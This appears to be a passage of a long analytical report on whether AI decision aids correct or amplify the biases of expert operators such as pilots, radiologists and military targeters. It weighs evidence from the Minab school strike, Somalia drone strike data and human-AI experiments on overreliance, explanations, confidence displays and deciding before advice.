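War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is misleading because it assumes that one person made every decision, one after another, on the day of the strikes. If 50 people had shared the review, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally confirm such targets in the one or two days before a strike. The public record does not show how many people reviewed the Minab site or for how long.

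The readings conflict less than Albergotti's headline suggests. Human failures explain how a school got onto a list of military targets, and pace might explain why nobody removed it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed both, along with staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and the one at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the site, and the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. Palantir has reasons to deflect blame, and the officials may also have reasons to spread it.

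The Pentagon has not settled the matter. It opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

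By then the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 22 November the government had still not given a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays The Atlantic. Everything known about Maven's part in the strike therefore comes from unnamed people and the company that makes Maven.

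### Somalia before and after Maven

Counting strikes gives evidence from more than a single case. Maven's image-recognition software arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before and after. The table gives the figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and its last row adds a calculation.

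| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rest came from the higher number of deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, according to a rough test that treats each strike as independent.

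Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes how in 2017 the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes, let less senior commanders approve them and required less certainty that civilians would be safe. Each change would be expected to increase strikes, civilian deaths or both, even without Maven. Because the new rules came shortly before Maven, the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

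*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version in The Intercept, does not claim that AI caused the rise, although its title suggests it. It names the other factors and accepts that establishing AI's role in civilian harm is close to impossible, because the number of strikes that used Maven is classified. It concludes more firmly that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that AI reduced harm. That is fair, but the same data would not show a benefit very clearly even if there had been one. A useful comparison would need strikes with and without Maven, in the same months and under the same rules.

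The death counts are also in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Airwars' figures are minimums drawn from reports of alleged strikes, so they depend on how many deaths become public.

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is better known. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim.

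If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but its output gave the commander no reason to think the people inside were fighters. As on the Vincennes, a person had to identify what the system had correctly detected. Here the detection made the error possible, since nobody would have attacked a vehicle they had not seen.

### From a case to a cause

A single well-documented accident can prove that a type of failure is possible. At Überlingen, a trained crew flew against a collision-avoidance command seconds before the collision, and the near miss over Japan makes it hard to dismiss that crew as a freak exception. Cases can also reveal failures that experimenters hadn't thought to test, such as a stall warning that stops when the stall gets worse.

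But individual cases don't show how often a failure happens. The Tornado accident suggests that crews trust machines too much, and Überlingen suggests that they trust them too little. Finding out which problem is more common would require counting the uneventful occasions as well as the disasters, as with plan continuation. The political scientist Steve Feldstein raised a similar question about Iran when he asked Congress whether the Pentagon was checking how accurate its thousands of strikes were. If Minab was the only school among 11,000 targets, it calls for a different response than if other schools were hit without becoming known.

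Bias is also hard to separate from other causes in these cases. The Army had taught the Patriot crew to trust the system, and the airliner's captain obeyed a controller he was supposed to rely on, according to his manual. A psychologist could describe both as biased, but an unbiased crew might have done the same under the same orders. At Minab, a careful reviewer who saw only a military label and a seven-year-old image could have approved the target with no AI involved.

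To test whether Maven changed the outcome, investigators would need to know what each reviewer saw and for how long, whether the screen showed the age of the image, and whether anyone looked at anything else. They could then give the same file to other reviewers, some with Maven and some without, and count how many approve the strike. Public reporting does not provide the information needed for even the first step. The Pentagon must report on civilian casualties every year, but the law does not specifically require it to state whether AI contributed to them. Klasing has proposed that it should.

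## Can AI advice correct an expert's own bias?

The bias that AI advice is meant to correct can also affect how an expert treats that advice. A crew continuing toward a storm may be worried about arriving late, have landed safely in worse weather, and have forgotten that another airport is twenty minutes away. A computer seems well placed to correct the crew because it isn't subject to these influences, but the crew still has to accept the correction.

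An aid could counter each of the four biases in a different way. For plan continuation, it could keep showing options the crew has dropped, such as the nearest open airport and how long they will still have enough fuel to reach it. It could also estimate the risk of landing by the same method at ten miles from the runway as at a hundred, whereas a crew at ten miles may see diverting as a certain loss. For confirmation bias, it could highlight evidence against the plan, such as a wind reading from the far end of the runway. For anchoring, it could estimate the cloud base from fresh measurements, without using the forecast the pilot read before take-off. For narrowed attention, it could sound an alarm about whatever the crew has stopped watching.

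A learned model might have some of the same difficulties as the crew. If engineers trained it on past arrivals, it would have very few examples of the failure it needed to predict, because nearly every crew that continued landed safely.

### Warnings about terrain

Since the 1970s, airliners have carried a ground-proximity warning system, which can alert a crew whose attention has narrowed. It is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground, as one crew did in 1972 while absorbed in a landing gear light. The original system measured the height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. An enhanced version, introduced in 1996, compares the aircraft's GPS position with a worldwide terrain database.

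Accidents fell after each version of the warning system was introduced. According to *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, from the US business aviation association NBAA, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal accidents of this kind a year before the system became mandatory, and two a year in the mid-1970s. NBAA (2026) credits the enhanced system with a 98% reduction among airlines over the past two decades. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* reports a smaller improvement, with the accident rate falling sevenfold, or about 86%, since 1998. It also credits electronic displays and better navigation, so the warnings do not account for the whole reduction.

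Comparing regions might help to separate these causes. Don Bateman, chief engineer at Honeywell, which makes the enhanced system, studied large jets registered in North America and western Europe, where the equipment is compulsory. FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* reports his finding that their accident risk had fallen by a factor of 100 since 1975, to one in 93 million flights, while the risk elsewhere was "stagnant" at one in 16 million. Bateman attributed only part of the improvement to the warnings. The figures are also hard to reconcile. A hundredfold fall implies a risk of about one in 930,000 flights in 1975. If the risk elsewhere had not changed, the rest of the world would have been 17 times safer than North America and western Europe at the time.

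Better evidence comes from individual flights. FlightGlobal reported Bateman's count of more than 30 incidents in which the enhanced system gave a crew timely warning of terrain. Bateman (2015) later reviewed flight histories recovered from the warning computers and wrote that most pilots recover after an alert. Some of those crews might have noticed the ground in time anyway, and Bateman's employer sold the equipment. Still, these pilots were heading for terrain on real flights and changed course after a machine warned them. *SE001*, a report on terrain warnings, describes two US government studies which found that the enhanced system could have prevented 95–100% of the accidents they analysed. That range is closer to an upper limit, since a crew also has to respond to the warning.

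The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wrote in 2007 that the early system gave so many false warnings that crews tended to ignore it or waste time deciding whether a warning was valid. Terrain accidents continue in business aviation, where the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) counts 38 accidents and 114 deaths between 2017 and 2025. NBAA is surveying pilots about the human factors that affect whether they comply with the alerts.

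Ground-proximity warnings have several advantages over most advice. They compare the aircraft's position with the ground, regardless of where the crew believes the aircraft is. The crew doesn't have to diagnose anything, because the response is to climb, and an unnecessary climb does little harm. Collision-avoidance commands have much the same advantages, but at Überlingen the airliner's crew had to weigh the command against a controller's contrary instruction. There is therefore good evidence that a machine can redirect a crew's attention, but much less reason to expect that it can change a captain's mind about a decision she has thought through.

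### Commenting on the expert's decision

A critiquing system waits for the expert to make a decision, then comments if it finds a problem. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues developed one for laboratory technologists who identify antibodies in blood. Smith had also worked on the flight-planning study in which pilots who saw a poor computer-generated route explored fewer alternatives. Critiquing is a natural response to that result because the expert has to search for a solution before the machine comments.

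In a cockpit, such a system might give no advice until the captain had chosen Faro, then warn her that the crosswind there exceeded the limit for a landing on one engine. This warning gives her a specific fact to check, whereas a ranked list with Casablanca at the top leaves her to work out why Faro came lower. The system also doesn't interrupt her when it detects no problem with her choice.

The drawback is that she may already have committed herself to Faro by telling air traffic control, the airline and the passengers, which makes changing her mind harder than it would have been two minutes earlier. In medicine, *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) points out that an aid can seem useful in an experiment but be superfluous in practice if its advice appears after a clinician has entered an order.

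A critic can also mislead when it flags nothing. If it uses the same wrong runway length as the captain, it won't flag her choice, and she may take that as approval. In the earlier example of a thousand airport decisions, a critic would miss 20 of the pilot's 200 errors if the two erred independently, but 100 if it erred only where the pilot did.

### Guidance that adapts to mental load

Ideally, an alarm for narrowed attention would respond to the pilot's state as well as the aircraft's. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system designed to do this. A sensor on the forehead uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software uses these readings to classify the pilot's working memory, perception and attention as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. A language model then chooses how to present the next checklist step. An overloaded pilot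 gets a short, mainly visual cue, while an underloaded one gets more detail and some combination of text, pictures and sound.

Eight pilots tested the adaptive guidance in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter. Each worked through nine preflight procedures three times, once with a checklist alone, once with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and once with the adaptive guidance. An error alert was available throughout. Technical problems made some of the brain data from two pilots unusable.

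The pilots' working memory was in the optimal state more often with adaptive guidance than with random guidance or the checklist alone. Their perception was optimal more often with adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone, but most often with random guidance. Attention, the measure most relevant to narrowed attention, did not differ between conditions.

The pilots also made more errors with the adaptive guidance. With the checklist alone, they made about 64% as many, a statistically significant difference. Wen and colleagues suggest that the tips may have made pilots complacent, while the bare checklist forced them to concentrate. The researchers report in their abstract that the system reduced completion times, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.30).

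Eight people are too few to show how pilots in general would respond. The task was also a poor test of bias, because the helicopter was on the ground and the checklist already specified the right action. The experiment does show that moving a pilot's measured mental load toward the optimum does not always reduce errors.

### When the machine agrees

Experts usually decide for themselves how much to believe advice, and people may believe it more readily when it matches their own view. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked for this among 28 pathology staff, who are not expert operators. They made tumour-cell estimates first without the AI and then with it. This appears to be the same experiment as the one on time pressure, so it doesn't independently confirm those results.

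The researchers selected cases in which both the first and the final estimates were wrong. They called the AI's figure congruent if it was within 15 percentage points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each figure contributed to the final answer.

| | AI close to the expert and wrong in the same direction | AI further from the expert |
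|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

These results suggest that experts rely more on a wrong AI when it shares their error, but the comparison is unfair. The researchers kept congruent cases only if the final estimate was also wrong in the same direction, which removed cases where the expert reconsidered and moved past the true value. They did not apply this filter to the other group. When the expert's first estimate and the AI's are close, it is also hard to determine with a model which one the final answer followed.

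The confidence scores don't show that agreement with the AI raised experts' confidence. Experts and AI probably agree most often on the easier images, where the expert would have been confident anyway. To test for an effect, the researchers would need to compare each expert's confidence in the same image before and after the expert saw the AI's figure.

Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure weakened the bias, because experts' final estimates remained less tied to their initial distance from the AI's figure. Each extra point of initial distance left an extra 0.65 points at the end without a time limit and 0.56 with one. But this drop would also occur if hurried experts simply moved further toward the AI on every image, whether or not it agreed with them. The same experiment found that they relied on the AI more when hurried, which could explain the drop without any change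 in their confirmation bias.

Other evidence is consistent with the main finding. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists favoured AI recommendations that matched their own judgment, and those who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of conflicting recommendations. They also cite Rosenbacke's study of doctors who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. The doctors had made these errors before seeing the AI's advice, so the AI did not necessarily cause them, but it failed to correct them and its agreement may have discouraged the doctors from reconsidering.

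Agreement can do further harm by making an expert overconfident before better evidence arrives. Suppose a captain is 80% sure that her aircraft is flying too fast, or odds of 4 to 1, and an aid that is normally right 90% of the time agrees with her. If she treats the aid as an independent source, she multiplies her odds by nine, to 36 to 1, and becomes 97% sure. But both relied on the same blocked airspeed probe, so the aid added no information and her odds should still be 4 to 1.

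Suppose a stall warning then sounds, and that it is ten times as likely to sound if the aircraft is too slow as if it is too fast. Starting from odds of 4 to 1 that the aircraft was too fast, she would now think there was only a 29% chance of that, and would probably change her mind. Starting from 36 to 1, she is still 78% sure that it is too fast, and may dismiss the warning as another fault. She reasons soundly about the warning in both cases, but the aid's agreement has made her too confident for good evidence to change her mind.

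### When the machine disagrees

An aid that disagrees with the expert is more likely to correct her, but experts may give it too little weight. The best evidence again comes from medicine rather than aviation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. In some cases the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

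The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its estimates and theirs would have outperformed 86% of them. With the AI's help, the radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to its figures on average, but their accuracy did not improve overall. Having the clinical history improved their accuracy slightly.

One reason was that the radiologists underweighted the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The researchers modelled each final judgment as a combination of the radiologist's own evidence and the AI's. Ideal reasoning would give each a weight of 1, but the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26.

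Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI supplies new evidence that is nine times as likely if the patient has the disease as if not. She should raise her estimate to 69%. With the weights the researchers estimated, she would raise it only to about 34%. If she recommends treatment only above 50%, the AI moves her estimate in the right direction but does not change her recommendation.

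Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI failed to help, because even a small adjustment in the right direction should improve some decisions and worsen none. The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. For example, suppose few patients have a condition, and the AI estimates a 30% chance that a particular patient has it. A radiologist who has already taken a suspicious shadow into account might expect a higher estimate from an AI analyzing the same X-ray. She should then lower her own estimate, but she raises it because 30% is well above the condition's usual rate. Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern when the AI's estimates were in the middle of the range.

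The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the radiologists were uncertain, and reduced it when they were confident that there was no disease. Predictions that confidently ruled out disease also improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. These effects roughly cancelled out. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct confident experts, though many of the confident radiologists were presumably already right.

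Experts can give an aid too little weight on average (reliance loss) and still follow it on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss). This could explain why they underweighted AI here but often followed wrong advice in other experiments. The radiologists also had to examine the X-ray anyway, whereas many pilots in the automation studies had an aid that replaced their checks.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also reports automation neglect. Experience with a particular aid might reduce this neglect. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI that detects blood clots in the lungs during real hospital work, radiologists disagreed with the AI much less often after its introduction, though large differences between radiologists persisted after years of use. Less disagreement could mean that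 they had learned when the AI was right, or only that they had stopped questioning its results.

### Are two better than one?

If people and AI corrected each other's errors, they should do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments. It used Hedges' g to compare different tasks, dividing the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

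| Combination compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 |
| Better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| Better of the two, where the human was stronger | +0.46 |
| Better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When the human was better than the AI, the combination did better on average than either alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In the same researchers' experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

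This would be encouraging for expert operators, because even an aid less accurate than the captain could make her more accurate, provided she can recognise its good advice. But the researchers inferred this explanation from the pattern of results and did not test it directly. The participants also included many students and online workers, who could be better than a weak AI at a task without being experts.

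Later work makes the exception less certain. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the human or AI alone (−0.35). However, they beat humans alone by a wide margin only where the AI was stronger than the human. The analysis covers different systems from the older one and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it does not directly overturn the older result. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis.

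When a cockpit must have a pilot, whether she does better with the aid than without it may matter more than whether the two together outperform the better of them alone. If the aid is more accurate than the pilot, she will probably do better with it, even if she sometimes misuses its advice. But neither analysis can show that this improvement comes from correcting a bias. An aid could raise accuracy just by reducing random errors, leaving the pilot as attached to her plan as before.

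### When correction works

An aid can correct an error only if it doesn't make the same one. In the mathematical model by Amin and colleagues, even people who mistakenly count shared evidence twice benefit from an aid whose information overlaps little with theirs. With moderate overlap, only a sufficiently capable aid helps. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the machine decide alone. A direct measurement of her distance from the ground is therefore more useful to a captain who misjudges her height than a sophisticated model that relies on her faulty altitude reading.

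The advice also needs to arrive before the expert commits to a course of action. At Überlingen, the airliner's crew had already begun to descend when the command to climb came. But if the advice comes before she has thought about the problem, it may narrow her search, as the computer's routes did in the flight-planning study. The best time may be after she has formed a view but before she has acted on it or announced it, though the evidence for this is thin. In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists always recorded their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and this order had no detectable effect on accuracy. But recording an estimate is a much weaker commitment than turning an aircraft toward an airport. Terrain warnings can work even after a crew has committed to an approach, probably because the crew has one rehearsed response and little to debate.

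If an expert has to weigh the AI's advice, she needs a quick way to check it. The crews who wasted time on early terrain warnings had only seconds to decide whether each one was real. She also needs to know which checks the system has already made. Some of the staff involved in the Minab strike may have misjudged this.

A crew ten miles from a runway with a storm at the far end could get useful advice from a wind sensor at that end, because it measures conditions they cannot see from the cockpit, they still have time to divert, and they can ask the controller to confirm the reading. A learned model that estimates a 4% chance of an accident on landing might use much more information, but the crew would have no comparable way to check its estimate.

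## Which designs, procedures and training reduce these errors?

The diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested whether pilots judge better when an aid gives them only facts to reason from, such as a wind reading from the far end of the runway, instead of a recommendation. The experiment used working professionals, a realistic task and a comparison group without AI, which few studies of AI advice have combined.

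### Four versions of one tablet

All 32 pilots had the same basic display, with a map of nearby airports and a table of their runways, weather, fuel and flying times. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight, one of which had no AI. In the recommendations group, the tablet suggested up to three airports once an emergency began. In the highlights group, it marked possible problems at nearby airports in yellow and red throughout the flight. It adjusted the marks when an emergency began, but never recommended an airport. The last group had highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

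Every pilot dealt with an engine failure, then a passenger's heart attack, then a power cut that closed Hamburg airport. The power cut tested overreliance because the tablet favoured Hanover but had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only the data in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic as overreliant.

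| | No AI | Recommendations | Highlights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided Hanover only for other reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time saved in the engine failure, compared with no AI | – | 85 s | 99 s | 119 s |

More pilots fell into the trap when the AI gave only recommendations than when they had no AI (one-sided p = 0.02). The evidence is not strong, because the researchers made three such comparisons with groups of eight. The result is consistent with the older flight-planning study, in which pilots who saw a computer's route explored fewer alternatives.

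The other versions are much less certain to be safer than recommendations alone. The apparent improvement was from six overreliant pilots to three, but groups of this size would differ by at least that much nearly a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good.

The second row of the table may be more informative than the first. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover because they preferred Berlin, and never discussed Hanover in depth, so they escaped the trap without noticing it. Five pilots without AI and five with both highlights and recommendations cited traffic, compared with three who had only highlights and two who had only recommendations. By this measure, highlights alone did little better than recommendations alone.

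The highlights seem to have acted as recommendations. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the tablet marked in red. Pilots without AI mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many of those with AI also thought the runways were fine but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it was why he had looked at Hanover. Even a display that only points out facts can mislead pilots if its designers highlight the wrong ones.

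The pilots' think-aloud comments give some idea of why the versions might differ. In the recommendations group, both pilots who thought of traffic had ignored the tablet's suggestions and worked out their own options. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with highlights had often picked an airport to use in a sudden emergency while the flight was still normal. Six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support then used the recommendation to confirm what they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight with recommendations alone.

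Pilots easily lost the benefit of this preparation. Handling the failed engine took several minutes, during which the aircraft moved a long way and their knowledge of nearby airports went out of date. When Hamburg closed, they needed an airport near the destination, but they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing.

The tablet did not always save time or change the decision. After the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and no version led to clearly faster decisions than having no AI. After Hamburg closed, decision times hardly differed. All 24 pilots with AI and seven of the eight without it took the sick passenger to Casablanca. Fourteen pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

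Thirty of the pilots said the tablet's main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the version without AI provided. Collecting the facts in one place may therefore help more than advice about them, though no group flew without the tablet to test this. Each pilot also flew alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots who can question each other.

### Explaining the advice

Designers could keep recommendations and add an explanation to each one, but a true explanation can still persuade someone of the wrong conclusion. A tablet that listed Hanover's good ground connections, workable weather and suitable runway would have made it look even better, while still leaving out traffic.

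Experiments on whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI give mixed results. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not consistently reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it. Zhang and colleagues cite similar problems among domain experts. They also cite a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations did reduce overreliance under certain conditions, but they doubt that those conditions are common in practice. A crew would also need time to read and check an explanation.

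In the diversion study, 17 pilots asked what the tablet took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, while only three asked why it gave a particular recommendation. Knowing what the aid took into account would help a pilot work out what it had left out. But the researchers had already told everyone that the AI ignored anything outside the table, and six of the eight pilots given recommendations still overlooked traffic. A general statement of an aid's limits is easy to forget when the aid has just produced a plausible answer.

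*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared explanations with other additions to AI advice. In the study, 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes. Each person answered a question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion plus one of six additions, including a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels and questions from the AI.

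The AI was right in 77.5% of cases. When its suggestion contradicted a person's correct answer, the person abandoned that answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, people abandoned 5% of their correct answers, which is a rough estimate of how often they change their minds for other reasons. Overall, their accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, and so remained well below the AI's 77.5%.

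The study does not establish which explanations help. According to its abstract, text explanations improved accuracy, but the results section first attributes the improvement to visual explanations and then reports that these made no significant difference. The result for confidence levels was stronger (p = 0.004), but only 18 people tried each addition. They were also considering each question for the third time, and no comparison group did so without an addition, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

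### Showing how sure the aid is

A confidence figure has an advantage over an explanation because a pilot can read "60%" at a glance. The figure is well calibrated if the aid is right 60% of the time when it shows 60%.

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, showing 99% confidence in half of them and 81% in the other half. If both figures are accurate, it makes five errors in the first 500 and 95 in the other 500. A pilot who checked only the recommendations marked 81% could catch up to 95 of the 100 errors. Without the figures, she would have to check all 1,000 or choose which to check at random. Confidence figures can therefore reduce discrimination loss (the harm from following an aid on the wrong occasions), which a general warning to trust the aid less does not address.

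Zhang and colleagues consider confidence displays more promising than explanations, because several experiments have found that such displays help people rely on AI appropriately. But they add that well-calibrated figures are hard to produce and that a model can be wrong with high confidence. At Hanover, a confidence figure based on the tablet's own criteria would probably have been high, because the tablet could not detect that it was missing something. A learned model in unfamiliar weather may have the same problem, and its high figure would then reassure the pilot when she most needed to doubt it.

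### Deciding before the advice appears

People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice cannot use that advice as their starting point. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested the effect of this order on members of the public in Spain (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). In their first experiment, 150 people used witness statements to assess the guilt of defendants in three mock criminal cases. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. About half saw the AI's assessment before judging the defendant, and the rest saw it afterwards.

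The wrong assessment reduced accuracy, particularly among people who saw it first. Part of this result follows from the design, since advice cannot affect a judgment that someone has already recorded. A harder test is whether people keep a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues describe a relevant experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. People who answered first did better and followed the AI's errors less than people who saw its answer first, but neither group avoided the errors completely. In another experiment, Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate.

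Deciding first may also make people too attached to their answer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had participants predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a computer's prediction and its 68% accuracy rate. Participants changed only a minority of their predictions, which could reflect either algorithm aversion or reasonable caution about a mediocre program.

These experiments used lay people, and in the chest X-ray study, deciding first had no detectable effect on the radiologists' accuracy. A pilot could benefit more, because she may skip her own assessment if the tablet shows its answer first.

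Deciding first takes time and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, leaves people without support while they make their first judgment. A pilot whose attention has narrowed to a failed engine may need help before she can name a sensible airport. With both highlights and recommendations, pilots could choose a likely airport during normal flight, then use the recommendation as a second opinion in an emergency. This takes no extra time in the emergency if the plan still fits.

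Airline crews already do something similar. A pilot in the diversion study said that a captain should not announce a preferred airport before asking the first officer, who would probably agree with it. He suggested that the tablet should also show its recommendation only after the crew had formed a view.

### Tools that question the operator

A critiquing system comments when it detects a fault in the operator's decision, but a tool can also display questions without first detecting a fault. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "reflection machines", which display questions about why the aid made its recommendation, whether another interpretation is possible and what the aid may have overlooked. They also recommend "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the advice. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, such as a warning that the tablet has no information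 on traffic. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as the number of other flights already heading for Hanover.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a reflection machine is less likely than an ordinary aid to cause automation bias, because it asks questions rather than stating facts that may be wrong. This is only partly convincing, because if the tool asks about wind and fuel, the pilot may think these are what matter and pay even less attention to traffic. They accept that operators could also start routinely giving any answer to get past the tool, and that too many defeaters could overload them.

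Their paper is philosophical and does not test either tool on operators. The closest evidence among these experiments is the diabetes study by Chen and colleagues, in which questions from the AI did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.30). The researchers suspect that the questions required too much effort. The study gives no reason to expect a benefit for pilots, though it cannot rule one out because it tested only 18 people choosing meals.

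Time is also a problem. Jovchevski and colleagues say that reflection machines need some time for thought and do not suit decisions made within seconds. A Patriot crew with one minute to identify a missile could not discuss it with a computer. The tools may be better suited to decisions that people prepare in advance, such as choosing military targets. A warning that the latest image of a building is seven years old takes a few seconds to read, and a reviewer with an hour left could act on it.

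### A second pair of eyes

Two people should catch more errors than one. If each of two pilots independently had a 50% chance of missing a contradiction between the aid and the instruments, both would miss it 25% of the time.

According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews and people working alone were equally prone to automation bias in a flight simulation. The bias also persisted in Mosier and Skitka's work with professional crews.

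This could be because the two pilots' errors are correlated. Both read the same message, expect the same aid to be right and may each assume that the other has checked. Their judgments would be more independent if one pilot read the recommendation while the other worked from the raw data. The experiment tested the effect of adding a person, not this procedure, so its result may not hold for other ways of dividing the work.

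In the same simulation, some of the student participants learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the aid's output. They did better than participants who had no such training and those who only received prompts to verify. Perhaps explaining how the error happens helps people recognise it, while they soon stop noticing a repeated instruction to check. But this result does not establish that the same training works for airline pilots, who already know that instruments can fail and have their own habits of checking.

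### Who has to answer for what

Some experiments suggest that people check an aid more carefully if they expect to be held accountable for the result. In a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), as described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were accountable for the tracking task or for nothing. An airline that holds its crews accountable mainly for punctuality might therefore direct their effort away from checking.

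Holding operators accountable has not helped in every study. Airline pilots tested by Mosier and colleagues did no better when told they would have to account for their performance. Captains are already legally and professionally responsible for their aircraft, so an experimenter's reminder may add little.

In an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard, Kupfer and colleagues also found no benefit from reminding people of their responsibility. Some participants received general information about the system, some were told it could make errors, and some were told they were responsible for the decision. Those told about possible errors checked more, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. The warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly. Self-ratings are weaker evidence than better decisions would be, but across the experiment, people who checked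 more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

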